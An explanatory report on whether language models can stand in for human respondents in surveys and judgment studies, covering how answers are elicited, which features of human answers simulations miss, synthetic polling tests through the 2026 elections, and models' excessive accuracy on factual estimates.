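# Can language models stand in for human respondents in judgment and elicitation studies?

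## What a simulated respondent is and what it must match

A simulated respondent is a language model instructed to answer a question as a particular person or kind of person would. A silicon sample is a set of simulated respondents used in place of a sample of people. Argyle and colleagues brought the method into political science in 2023, using a model to answer American survey questions from participants' demographic profiles. Researchers have since tried simulating consumers, subjects in psychology experiments and experts estimating risks.

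The most obvious reason to simulate respondents is to save money. Fewer people respond to surveys than used to, so pollsters have to contact more people, and one provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, according to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*. A model completes the same questionnaire almost instantly. Simulation also lets researchers avoid showing people harmful material or revealing trade secrets to them, and *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) says most people agree that it is desirable in both cases. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) list more ambitious hopes from the literature: sampling elites and small minorities, running questionnaires that would exhaust a human, and simulating people from the past.

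Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, a sceptical post from his graduate seminar on forecasting, adds that simulation appeals because it offers control. A perfect simulator would let a social scientist change anything about a population and see the effect. He doesn't object to leaving people out of an election forecast, which can later be checked against the ballot count. Public opinion has no such count, so simulated answers can only be checked against human ones. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding which features of the human answers a simulation has to reproduce.

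### From persona prompt to answer

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To simulate a respondent, the researcher writes a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a particular person, such as a married, Republican 52-year-old nurse in Ohio. The question and its answer options follow. If the prompt instead contains a real person's earlier answers or interview, the simulated respondent is called a digital twin of that person.

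To have the model write an answer, software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how often the less likely tokens come up. *Tastes without distinction* (2026) set the temperature to 1.0 and drew 30 answers per survey participant from GPT-4.1, and 15 each from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1.

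Researchers can also read the model's token probabilities instead of having it write an answer. In a question about the 2016 US election, the token "Don" points to Donald Trump, so its probability can serve as the chance that this respondent picks him. But a model answering freely might have begun with "My answer is", in which case the first token carries little information about the choice. Other researchers ask the model to state a percentage for each option, or let it answer freely and then sort the text into a category.

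The method used to get an answer from the model changes the results. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on four surveys of political attitudes, using ten openly available models and 32 million simulated answers. On the three surveys about vote choice, forcing the model to output one valid option raised the score for matching individual voters by 0.15 to 0.24, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with reading first-token probabilities. Forced choice also made the answers more consistent when the options were reversed or labelled with letters. For the largest models, agreement between the versions was 0.74 under forced choice and 0.27 under first-token probabilities, where 1 is full agreement. Having the model state percentages worked best for matching the distribution of answers in a group.

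The kind of model also matters. A base model has learned only to continue text, so researchers give it the opening of an interview transcript and let it continue as the interviewee. An instruction-tuned model has had further training (often called post-training) to be a helpful assistant, so researchers can tell it directly to answer as a particular person. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested three matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on 59 questions about the economy from a Pew Research Center panel. They measured error by total variation distance, the share of simulated answers that would have to switch options to match the human distribution. When the models answered as individual respondents, the average error was 0.26 for the base models and 0.42 for the instruction-tuned ones, largely because the instruction-tuned models kept producing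 near-identical text. Giving every option an equal share produces an error of 0.27, so on this measure even the base models barely improved on having no information. When the models stated percentages directly, the instruction-tuned ones generally did better, and Claude Opus 4.6 got the error down to 0.14.

Instruction tuning can make a model worse at simulating respondents even when the model is asked to state percentages. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 20 datasets and had the instruction-tuned ones state percentages. It found that tuning improved simulation on questions where most people agree and worsened it on questions that divide them. The models it tested date from 2025 or earlier.

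### Human error is part of the target

Judgment studies record how people estimate, rate and choose, and where they go wrong. Elicitation studies ask people, usually experts, to estimate things nobody can look up, such as the chance of an accident at a new type of plant. In a Delphi study, a structured form of elicitation, experts give estimates, see anonymous feedback and revise. AI developers also depend on overseers, people whose judgments are used to train an AI system or to approve or reject what it does.

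Much of this research concerns systematic error. Respondents are overconfident when their stated confidence exceeds their accuracy, or when their uncertainty ranges are too narrow to contain the truth as often as they claim. They are well calibrated when their stated confidence matches the share of their answers that are correct. Anchoring occurs when a number seen beforehand pulls a later estimate toward it. Central tendency occurs when ratings or estimates shift toward the middle of a scale or range.

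A stand-in has to make these errors too, in the same direction and to about the same degree. Suppose a safety agency wants to know how far to trust engineers' 90% confidence ranges, which in fact contain the truth only half the time. A simulated panel whose ranges contain the truth 90% of the time would forecast better than the engineers, but the agency could not use it to learn how much to widen the engineers' ranges.

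Hullman and colleagues describe studies that treat agreement with economic theory as evidence of a good simulation, although models often fit the theory better than people do. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, list "hyper-rationality" among five ways digital twins distort the people they copy.

### One question, three simulations

In a hypothetical survey, half of the people answer 2 on a 0–10 scale and half answer 8. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 3. Three simulations are meant to reproduce these people's answers.

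| | Answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Correlation with the people's answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Half 2, half 8 | 5 | 3 | | |
| Simulation A | 4 for each person who said 2, 6 for each who said 8 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Simulation B | Half 2 and half 8, assigned to people at random | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Simulation C | 5 for everyone | 5 | 0 | Undefined | 0.7 |

Accuracy here is one minus the ratio of the average absolute error to the range of the scale, the formula that Peng and colleagues use. Simulation A is off by 2 points for every person. Simulation B is exactly right for half of the people and off by 6 points for the rest, so its average error is 3 points. Simulation C is off by 3 points for every person.

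A pollster who wanted only the mean could use any of the three simulations. Simulation A has the highest accuracy and ranks the people perfectly, but it makes a deep split look like a mild difference of opinion. Only Simulation B shows how divided the public is, but it provides no information about any particular person. Simulation C shows no disagreement at all, yet it is as accurate as Simulation B.

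In real data too, a model can match people's average answers better than the spread of their answers. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a preregistered study, compared simulated and human answers to 22 survey questions. The model ranked the questions by average answer fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.71 with the human ranking) but ranked them by variance poorly (0.31). Its answers also varied less than people's, with a mean variance of 0.06 against 0.10, a shortfall called under-dispersion.

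Any good predictor would show some under-dispersion. Many prediction methods square the errors before averaging them. By that measure, Simulation C, which always answers 5, has an average squared error of 9, while Simulation B, with its realistic mix of answers, has one of 18. A predictor that cannot tell who belongs to which half therefore does best by answering 5 every time. Consistent with this, *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) reports that random forests, a standard statistical method that uses no language model, kept 0.72 of the human spread, within the language models' range of 0.67 to 0.85. But limited information cannot be the whole explanation, because *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that post-training removed about half of the spread in answers while adding very little accuracy.

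**Differences between groups** can be too small or too large in a simulation. If the 2s in the example all come from one party and the 8s from another, the true gap is 6 points, but Simulation A shows a gap of 2. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that base models shrank the distances between groups to about 70% of their human size, while instruction-tuned models roughly doubled them. Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) report in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that synthetic samples in the Pew Research Center's own test exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers nearly universal. A model that gives every member of a group the group's most typical answer can easily produce both exaggerated differences between groups and under-dispersion within them.

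A model can match the overall average and still get the difference between groups wrong. If it puts one party's donations slightly too high and the other's slightly too low, the errors cancel in the average but add up in the difference. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues (2024) in which using labels that were 90% correct in a regression biased the estimate by roughly 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

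A digital twin is meant to match **one person's answer** and to do well on **correlation across people**. Accuracy measures how close the simulation comes to each individual's answer. Correlation across people measures whether those who answered high also come out high in the simulation. Shifting all the simulated answers or compressing their range doesn't change this correlation, which is why Simulation A scores a perfect 1. Some studies instead correlate one person's answers with the twin's across many questions. That figure tends to be higher but less informative, because if nearly everybody rates honesty above littering, a generic set of answers will correlate well with almost anyone's.

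A simulated respondent must also match how one person's answers go together. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) points out that a model which answers each question separately from the same persona can get every question's distribution right and still lose the links between one person's answers. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) measure how well a simulated sample covers the combinations of answers that people give. They compute the distance from each human respondent to the most similar simulated one over 100 questions, take the 95th percentile of those distances, and divide it by the same percentile for distances between humans. A score of 1 means that the simulated sample covers the population as well as another human sample would, and higher scores mean worse coverage. On the World Values Survey,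 six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. Drawing every answer independently from the human distribution, which removes any link between a respondent's answers, scored 1.16. A statistical model that also reproduced how pairs of answers go together scored 1.04. Both of these baselines had an advantage because they were fitted to the same people they were tested on. Stronger models and longer prompts made some simulations as good as the independent draws or slightly better, but none matched the statistical model.

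**The effect of an experimental treatment** is the difference in average responses between people who saw something (a message, a price, an anchor) and people who did not. A simulation can get this effect right even when its averages are wrong. For example, if the treatment moves people's average from 5 to 6 and the simulation's from 7 to 8, the effect is the same. In the largest comparison that Hullman and colleagues review, Cui and colleagues (2025) reran 156 psychology and management studies with language models, which reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also produced a significant effect in up to 83% of the experiments where people had shown none. The digital twins in *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reproduced most of the classic effects tested but reversed the sunk-cost effect, people's tendency to stick with something because they have already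 paid for it.

### Ceilings, baselines and leakage

When people answer the same questions again two weeks later, some of their answers change. Test-retest reliability measures how closely people match their own earlier answers. Researchers use it as a ceiling because they reason that no simulation should predict a person better than that person does. They often divide a simulation's accuracy by this ceiling, so if people reproduce 80% of their own answers and a simulation matches 68%, the simulation reaches 85% of the ceiling. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a market-research method that reached about 90% of the ceiling in ranking personal-care products by how likely people were to buy them.

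Such percentages can make a simulation look better than it is. Suppose people in the 0–10 example matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of 0.9. Simulation C, which answers 5 for everyone, would then reach 78% of the ceiling. Ahnert and colleagues set a different upper bound for individual answers by training random forests on the human data to measure how well a person's attributes can predict their answers.

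A score therefore needs a floor as well. Picking whole numbers from 0 to 10 blindly would earn an accuracy of about 0.65 in the example. Peng and colleagues found much the same with real questions, where random answers scored 0.629 and full digital twins 0.748. They also ran an empty persona, with the same prompt for everyone, and a persona with demographics only, which show how much the personal detail adds. The benchmark by Hu and colleagues has the floor built in:

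S = 100 × (1 − distance from model to people ÷ distance from equal shares to people)

A perfect match scores 100, and giving each option an equal share scores 0. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0.

Leakage can make all of these figures look better than they are. It occurs when a model's training data included the study or its results, so the model can recall the results instead of predicting them. The famous experiments on human judgment are the worst affected, since textbooks and websites have retold them for decades. Recall could push a model toward either the published human error or the correct answer printed beside it in the textbook. Few studies check for leakage. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with human subjects, only one of which tested the models on new scenarios.

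The surest way to avoid testing a model on answers it has memorised is to use questions whose answers did not exist when it was trained. Ahnert and colleagues added the 2025 German election to their older surveys for this reason. Researchers can search a model's training data directly if it is published, but developers of the largest commercial models usually publish only a cut-off date. Manning and Horton (2025), whose approach Hullman and colleagues recommend, define a complete family of scenarios in advance, such as every version of an economic game with a given range of players and budgets. They collect human answers for a random selection, tune the prompts on one part and measure accuracy on the other. The resulting estimate is sound for that family even if the model has memorised some of the scenarios, but it does not extend to scenarios outside the family.

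## Political polls, from the first study to the 2026 elections

### The first studies

Political scientists first tried silicon samples on elections, where they could check the answers person by person. The American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters, had recorded the backgrounds and votes of thousands of Americans. Argyle and colleagues (2023) turned the backgrounds of participants between 2012 and 2020 into short descriptions and had OpenAI's GPT-3 predict each person's vote from them. The predictions matched the reported votes about 90% of the time, according to the summary in Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026).

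That is far better than naming the more popular candidate for everyone, which is right only about half the time in elections this close. The result is less impressive given that the descriptions included each person's party. Most Americans who identify with a party vote for its candidate, so guessing from party alone could also have scored well. GPT-3's training text also included years of commentary on who had voted for whom in 2012 and 2016. The study showed that a persona prompt can draw on this kind of knowledge, but not whether the method would work on a question that nobody had yet asked people.

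Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, had ChatGPT answer the ANES "feeling thermometers", on which people rate how warmly they feel toward a group. The average ratings were close to the human ones, but the answers varied far less, and the same prompt gave different results over three months. They then ran regressions to estimate how ratings differ by age, race or some other trait among people who are otherwise alike. Of the coefficients estimated from ChatGPT's answers, 48% differed significantly from those estimated from the human answers. The simulated data would therefore often have misled political scientists, who mostly use survey data to learn who thinks what and why.

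Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) note in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* that ChatGPT also overstated political polarisation and partisans' certainty in that study, and did worse when the personas left out party and ideology. They complain that later papers have generally cited the study as an example of how well models reproduce averages. They also cite *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which found that the models' opinions matched those of some groups of Americans much less closely than others, with older adults, Mormons and widowed people among the worst matched.

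### Familiar questions and new ones

Later tests used current polls instead of past elections. Verasight, which ran several of these tests, sells access to a panel of human respondents, so it has a commercial interest in synthetic polls doing badly. But its reports describe their methods in detail and include cases where synthetic polls did well.

The first of these reports, *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025), used a persona for each of 1,500 American adults whom the company had surveyed in June 2025, giving the person's age, gender, race, education, income, state, ideology and party. Morris prompted several OpenAI models for the single most likely answer to each question. The models' average errors per answer option ranged from 4 to 23 percentage points. The small, cheap GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate, ahead of the newer o3 and GPT-5. The 4-point figure somewhat overstates the accuracy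 a pollster could expect, because a pollster with no human answers to compare against would not have known which model to pick.

GPT-4o-mini came fairly close on overall approval of President Trump. In its simulation, 39% of the sample approved and 60% disapproved, compared with 42% and 55% of the actual respondents. It was much less reliable about individuals. It put roughly a fifth of approvers and a fifth of disapprovers on the wrong side, and many of these errors cancelled out in the total.

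Morris also asked about a proposal to limit cities' power to pass restrictive zoning rules, so that developers could build more homes. The debate was newer than the model's training data.

| | People | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Limit local zoning rules | 28% | 59% |
| Keep them unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know | 29% | 0% |

A politician relying on the simulation would have thought that a clear majority backed a policy that little more than a quarter of people supported. The prompt partly explains the missing "don't know" answers. If a persona has a 30% chance of being unsure and a 40% chance of favouring the proposal, a method that always takes the most likely answer will never record "don't know" for that persona. But this can't be the only problem, because the simulation also got wrong which of the two substantive answers was more common.

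Giving the model more information did not reliably improve its estimates. When Morris added 50 examples of real people's answers to the prompt, the best model's error rose from 4 points to 6. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, describe a second study in which the company added turnout records, each person's view of Trump's tariffs, step-by-step reasoning and a newer model. The estimates of the congressional vote improved, but those of Trump's approval got worse. They attribute this to how the model weights each trait. An ordinary survey regression learns the weights from data, while a prompted model uses weights learned from text written for other purposes, so an additional true fact about a person can make its guess worse.

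In their third study, GPT-5.2 simulated 2,000 respondents on 52 questions outside the most heavily polled topics. The questions covered health care, education, technology and other subjects, with 305 answer options in all. The average error was 14.5 points per option. With about six options per question, the average option attracts only 17% of the answers, so the error is nearly as large as that average share. About 43% of the simulated answers would have had to switch options to match the human ones (the total variation distance).

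The best evidence in favour of synthetic polling comes from the fourth study, in which Morris and colleagues tried to build the strongest system they could. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from census records, which contain no political information. They then fitted statistical models to about 15,000 human interviews to predict a person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of the economy and news habits from demographics and place, and gave each simulated person a set of these traits. For each person, they had GPT-5.4 output the probability of choosing each answer to 16 questions. Finally, they weighted the sample as a pollster would.

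The system's results differed from the human results by 1.8 points per option on the generic ballot (which party people want to vote for in the congressional election) and by 2.1 points on Trump's approval. For comparison, Morris and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of 1,000 from the human interviews and measured how far each sample's results differed from those of the full set. On those two questions, the synthetic poll was almost as accurate as a real poll of that size. Across highly polarised questions, the system's errors were about 60% smaller than in the team's first experiments.

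It did much worse on other questions, with errors of 8.8 points on statehood for Washington, DC; 9.2 on deportation policy; 11.0 on the federal budget; and 12.8 on whether people had heard about the recent American military action in Venezuela, which took place after the model's training data ended. The average error over all 16 questions was 6.6 points. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7, because a larger sample reduces only chance variation, and these errors came from the model and the personas. Morris and colleagues attribute about 3.6 points of the average error to the political traits they had estimated for each person and the other 3 to the language model.

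Morris and colleagues estimate that party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in presidential approval and the generic ballot, so a model given those three facts about a person has little variation left to predict. Pollsters have also published thousands of results on Trump's approval, which the model could have drawn on. Either fact could explain the low errors, and this test cannot separate their effects. Under either explanation, the method works best where human polls are already plentiful. The method also relied on human polling in this test. Morris and colleagues put the cost of the 15,000 interviews at $65,000 to $70,000, and the same interviews supplied the human percentages that the system had to match.

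### Fourteen Senate races

Elections can separate prediction from recall if the forecast comes before the vote. Morris describes a 2024 article by Yu and colleagues in which a language model reproduced the state results of the 2020 presidential race with a correlation above 0.9. But those results could have been in the model's training data, and a high correlation across states takes little skill because most American states vote much as they did four years earlier.

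Verasight therefore produced synthetic forecasts of 14 competitive Senate races in the November 2026 midterms and froze them five weeks before election day. The company built a table of the electorate with 21 million cells, each representing a combination of traits, and adjusted it to the 2024 election results and the Pew Research Center's 2026 party identification figures. It drew 1,000 personas per state from this table and used a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 to estimate how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. It then compared the forecasts, and the polling averages from the same date, with the preliminary returns.

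| | Synthetic forecast | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, of 14 | 9 | 10 |

These are errors in the margin between the two parties, which are about twice as large as errors in either candidate's share of the vote. The root mean square also gives large misses more weight. Neither column is directly comparable to the 1.8 points on the generic ballot.

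Most of the difference between the columns comes from the lean. Squaring each error and subtracting the square of the lean leaves the part that varies from race to race, about 6.0 points for the synthetic forecasts and 5.1 for the polls. GPT-6 was nearly as good as the polls at predicting which states would be better for which party, but noticeably worse at predicting the national mood. The human polls' errors leaned the same way. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) reports that pre-election polls generally got the direction right but understated the Democrats' advantage.

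A likely reason for the larger lean is that the model relied too much on 2024, a Republican year. The synthetic respondents were least accurate for young voters, independents who lean to neither party and people who had not voted in 2024. These groups are the hardest to predict from party and past vote, and the most likely to have changed since 2024, which a poll can detect by asking them.

Freezing the forecasts rules out the most damaging kind of leakage, since GPT-6's training data could not have included results that did not exist. The data could still have included each state's voting history and perhaps some early polls of these races, but a human forecaster would use the same information. The test measures the gap between the two methods less reliably. All 14 races took place on one day and shared one national swing, so they are far from independent, and the methods differed by only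 one race in the number of winners called. Measuring the language model's own contribution would also require running the same table of voters without it, for example by assuming that everybody votes for their party. Still, Verasight argues that elections are close to a best case for synthetic polling, because party predicts votes so well, and even here the polls did somewhat better.

Synthetic polls circulated during the campaign anyway. *Why Polling Is Difficult This year* (Bessette Pitney Text, 2026) quotes an article in *The Hill* by Pew's president, Michael Dimock, who wrote that polls with no human respondents were becoming more common and were not a reliable substitute for surveys. He treated synthetic polls separately from made-up ones, which also circulated.

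### Group differences: too large or too small?

Dimock was drawing on an experiment that Pew had published in September. Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, compared digital twins' answers with the results of high-quality polls. The twins estimated public opinion poorly overall, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. They also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and gave some answers almost unanimously. Pew also has a stake in the matter, though it is a nonprofit and sells no panel. It promises that real people answer its surveys and that it does not use AI to model public opinion (Deane, 2026, *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*).

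In Verasight's Senate test, by contrast, the synthetic voters made demographic differences too small. They mostly got the direction of those differences right, with a correlation of 0.79 against the group estimates in CNN's voter poll. Morris and colleagues had similarly found in June that their simulated Democrats were not Democratic enough and their simulated Republicans not Republican enough. The average error was 13.8 points among Democrats and 11.7 among Republicans, compared with 6.6 for the whole sample.

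Yet in 2025 the same company had found that a simulation exaggerated how much Black adults differed from the whole sample. In the poll that Morris used, 70% of Black adults disapproved of Trump, 15 points more than in the whole sample. In the simulation, 85% did, a gap of 25 points.

Verasight asked for each persona's most likely answer in 2025 and for probabilities in both of the 2026 tests. This choice can change the measured gap between the parties. Suppose that 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a policy, and that the model has accurate information about this. If the prompt asks for the most likely answer, every Democratic persona will support the policy and every Republican persona will oppose it, so the gap grows from 40 points to 100. If the prompt asks for probabilities, the model can report 70% and 30%, which preserves the gap. But if its probabilities are too close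 to an even split, such as 60% and 40%, the gap shrinks to 20 points. Verasight also used different models and personas in these tests, so the change of method can explain the reversal only in part.

Personas can make groups look too similar. Morris and colleagues predicted party, ideology and 2024 vote with separate statistical models, each based on demographics and place. If these models assigned the traits independently, some personas would have been conservative Republicans who voted for Kamala Harris, a rare combination among real voters. A language model could reasonably be expected to give such a person answers somewhere in the middle. This would pull each party toward an even split but leave demographic groups largely unaffected. Morris and colleagues found this pattern and called it paradoxical, because the simulation still captured how heavily Black voters, young people and college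 graduates lean Democratic.

Other features of a persona tend to make models exaggerate differences between groups. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) changed one demographic detail in a persona at a time. The models' answers changed with every detail, including ones that made no such difference among people. A model can also count the same influence twice. If two groups vote differently mainly because they differ in party, then group membership should change the answer little once the persona states the party. A model that adjusts its answer once for the party and again for the group will overstate the difference.

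The subject of the question also matters, but studies disagree on how. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, covering seven topics from health to politics. The models understated group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and different models sometimes distorted the same group in opposite ways on the same question. They tended to erase differences in access to services and other lived experience, while exaggerating some differences by education, sex and race. *Necessary for What?* (2026) reports nearly the reverse: models preserved differences in circumstances and flattened or reversed differences in attitudes, above all for religion and ethnic origin. The two papers may have counted different things as circumstances. For instance, whether someone owns a car is easy to guess from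 a persona's stated income, but how long they waited to see a doctor is not.

As a crude alternative, Ratto also gave every group the whole survey's average answer. This was more accurate than the models' group-by-group answers. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since the average comes from the human survey and a model may get the overall level wrong as well as the group differences. Even so, anyone who already had a survey's overall result would have done better on these questions to assume no group differences than to use the models' answers. The models were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

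Models exaggerate the differences between groups in some cases and compress them in others, depending on the prompt, the persona, the model and the topic. Pollsters therefore can't apply one fixed correction. They would need human answers from the same groups on similar questions to know whether to shrink or stretch the differences.

### Party stereotypes, rare groups and the order of the facts

Shor and colleagues looked more closely at which facts in a persona the models use. They tested 18 models, from small ones that run on a single computer to large commercial ones, on 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey with over 17,000 respondents. They chose 2021 so that every model's training data would extend to that year. This gave the models a fair chance of knowing the policy debates, but it also means the test cannot rule out leakage.

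Besides plain accuracy, they used a stricter measure called proportionate reduction in error:

PRE = (E₁ − E₂) ÷ E₁

E₁ is the number of mistakes you would make by predicting the majority's answer for everyone, and E₂ is the number the model makes. On a question where 90% of people agree, a model that is right 88% of the time makes 12 mistakes per hundred people, compared with 10 for the majority rule, so its PRE is −0.2. On a question that splits people 60 to 40, a model that is right 72% of the time makes 28 mistakes instead of 40, so its PRE is 0.3. By such measures, the models beat random guessing and larger ones generally beat smaller ones, but Shor and colleagues judged none of them accurate enough for marketers or public officials to rely on.

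The models relied heavily on party for every issue, and there was much less evidence that they used the rest of the persona accurately. Relying on party works well for guessing votes but badly for people who do not fit the pattern, and accuracy fell substantially for uncommon combinations such as Black Republicans. Advocates of silicon samples often recommend them for such groups, because pollsters struggle to reach enough of their members. But a group that seldom appears in surveys probably seldom appears in training data either, and where the model has little data it falls back on stereotypes of party or race, which conflict for Black Republicans.

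The most troubling result came when Shor and colleagues changed only the order of the facts in each persona, keeping the facts and their wording the same. Estimates of overall public support for a policy moved by ten points or more in some cases. Human surveys have order effects too, since people may answer a question differently depending on what an interviewer asked just before. But those effects arise in the respondents, and survey researchers can study them as facts about how people think, whereas listing a persona's age before or after her state changes nothing about the person described.

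For a poll of 1,000 people, the usual margin of error is about 3 points either way, which describes how much the results would vary if the pollster drew another random sample. A researcher can report the same margin for a synthetic poll, or a much smaller one, by generating more respondents. But that margin leaves out the variation that comes from reordering the facts in the persona, which can be several times as large. The researcher can at least measure this variation by running the same poll with the facts in several orders and publishing the full range of results. If the researcher publishes only one result, readers can't tell whether another order would have reversed the majority, and a researcher who tried several orders can choose the most convenient result.

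## Factual estimates: are simulated people as wrong and as overconfident as real ones?

Many judgment studies use factual questions, such as how many bones the human body has, rather than the opinion questions used in polls. Because factual questions have correct answers, researchers can measure how far off people are and whether they know it. To simulate such a study, a model has to give wrong answers to questions it could easily get right.

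### The hyper-accuracy distortion

Some of the best-known research of this kind concerns the wisdom of crowds, the finding that a group's average or median estimate is often closer to the truth than most of its members' estimates. In 1907 Galton reported on 787 guesses of the weight of an ox. The middle half of the guesses spanned 74 pounds, but the median was only 9 pounds off.

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, tried to simulate a crowd like this. They combined 500 surnames with the titles Mr, Ms and Mx to get 1,500 simulated people, and asked each one ten questions. Five came from Moussaïd and colleagues' 2013 study of 52 people, and Aher and colleagues wrote the other five. They specified in the prompt that the person could not look anything up and should guess if unsure. The table gives the median answer to the five older questions,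 followed in brackets by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the answers.

| Question | Correct answer | People | GPT-3 base model | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult's body | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (0) |
| Melting point of aluminium, °C | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) |
| 100 °C in degrees Fahrenheit | 212 | 200 (195) | 100 (132) | 212 (0) |
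| Earth days in a Martian year | 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 687 (0) |
| Speed of sound in air, m/s | 343 | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 340 (0) |

A range of zero means that at least half of the simulated people gave the same answer. With GPT-4, that answer was correct, either exactly or after rounding, on all ten questions. Aher and colleagues called this the hyper-accuracy distortion.

The distortion makes a simulated crowd useless for studying human error. For any set of estimates, the average squared error of the individuals equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance of the estimates. If everyone gives the same answer, the variance is zero and the mean is no more accurate than the individual answers, so researchers can't use the simulated crowd to study the wisdom of crowds. Real people can also share the same mistake. At least half of the people in the 2013 study put the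 Martian year at 365 days or fewer, presumably because they were thinking of Earth's, and a researcher looking for widespread misconceptions would never find this one by asking GPT-4. An experiment on whether discussion or training improves people's estimates would also fail, because the simulated people's estimates would have no room to improve.

Aher and colleagues also worried about teaching software, because a science tutor built on such a model might assume that every pupil knows the melting point of aluminium. When they asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old imagining a drive to the moon, the child in the story divided 238,900 miles by 60 miles an hour and got 3,982 hours, or 166 days.

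The base model's answers in the table vary widely, as people's do, but they are often wrong in different ways. Its estimates of the number of bones were three times as spread out as people's, and its median answer to the Fahrenheit question was 100, the number given in the question. One small early model put the number of bones at 6, with almost no spread. An intermediate version of GPT-3 gave answers about Mars that were close to people's, with a median of 366 and a range of 322, but it gave the exact melting point of aluminium with no spread.

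Aher and colleagues suspected that instruction tuning caused the distortion, because the distortion grew across successive versions of GPT-3. They could not confirm this because OpenAI had not published how the versions differed. Later work suggests that instruction tuning is at most part of the cause. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that base models also struggle to leave out what a persona would not know, because they learned from Wikipedia and many books. Base models reproduce many typical human misconceptions and faulty problem-solving methods, but usually less often than people do.

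### Newer models and simulated schoolchildren

A model could have memorised the answers to all ten of these questions. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, tested models on reading comprehension, where the answer has to come from a supplied text. They had about 71,800 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11, covering 750 questions on 156 texts. They told six models to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old in Norway and warned in the prompt that the pupil might not always be right.

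The researchers split the 80 school classes into halves and compared one half with the other to see how much two groups of real pupils differ. The last column of the table shows how far each group's distribution of individual scores was from that of the comparison half, where 0 means the two are identical.

| | Correct answers | Distance from real pupils' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils, comparison half | 69% | |
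| Pupils, other half | 66% | 0.006 |
| Random guessing | 38% | 0.518 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 0.732 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% | 0.773 |

Random guessing came closer to the pupils' score distribution than any of the models did. This is mainly because guessers' scores vary while the models' scores bunch together near the top; random guesses would not show which questions children find hard. Balog and Bakken also conclude that more capable models simulate pupils worse. The differences between models are small, since all six got at least 95% right, but there is no sign that the problem is going away as models improve. Writing the whole prompt in Norwegian did not help either.

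The wording of the prompt may explain some of the excess accuracy. If 69% of pupils get each question right, the typical answer to every question is the correct one. A model that always gave the typical answer would therefore score 100%, even if its estimates of how many pupils get each question wrong were exact. Verasight's early polls had the same problem when they asked for each persona's most likely answer. But the wording cannot be the whole explanation, because Balog and Bakken sampled the models' answers at random, at a temperature of 0.7. At that temperature, a model that assigned a probability of 69% to the right answer to a true-or-false question would pick it about 76% of the time, far below 96%.

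It is hard to make a model err as often as people do just by telling it to make human mistakes. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) compared models with people who had shown status quo bias, a preference for whichever option is presented as the current one. Models told to act with biases showed more of this bias than the people had.

Balog and Bakken instead had the model read the text, note down a limited number of statements, and answer from these notes alone. The limit imitates a child's limited working memory. This brought the scores of several models considerably closer to the pupils'. The method suits a reading test, where everything the reader needs is in one text. Somebody guessing the melting point of aluminium draws on years of schooling and reading, and no prompt lists what that person has learned.

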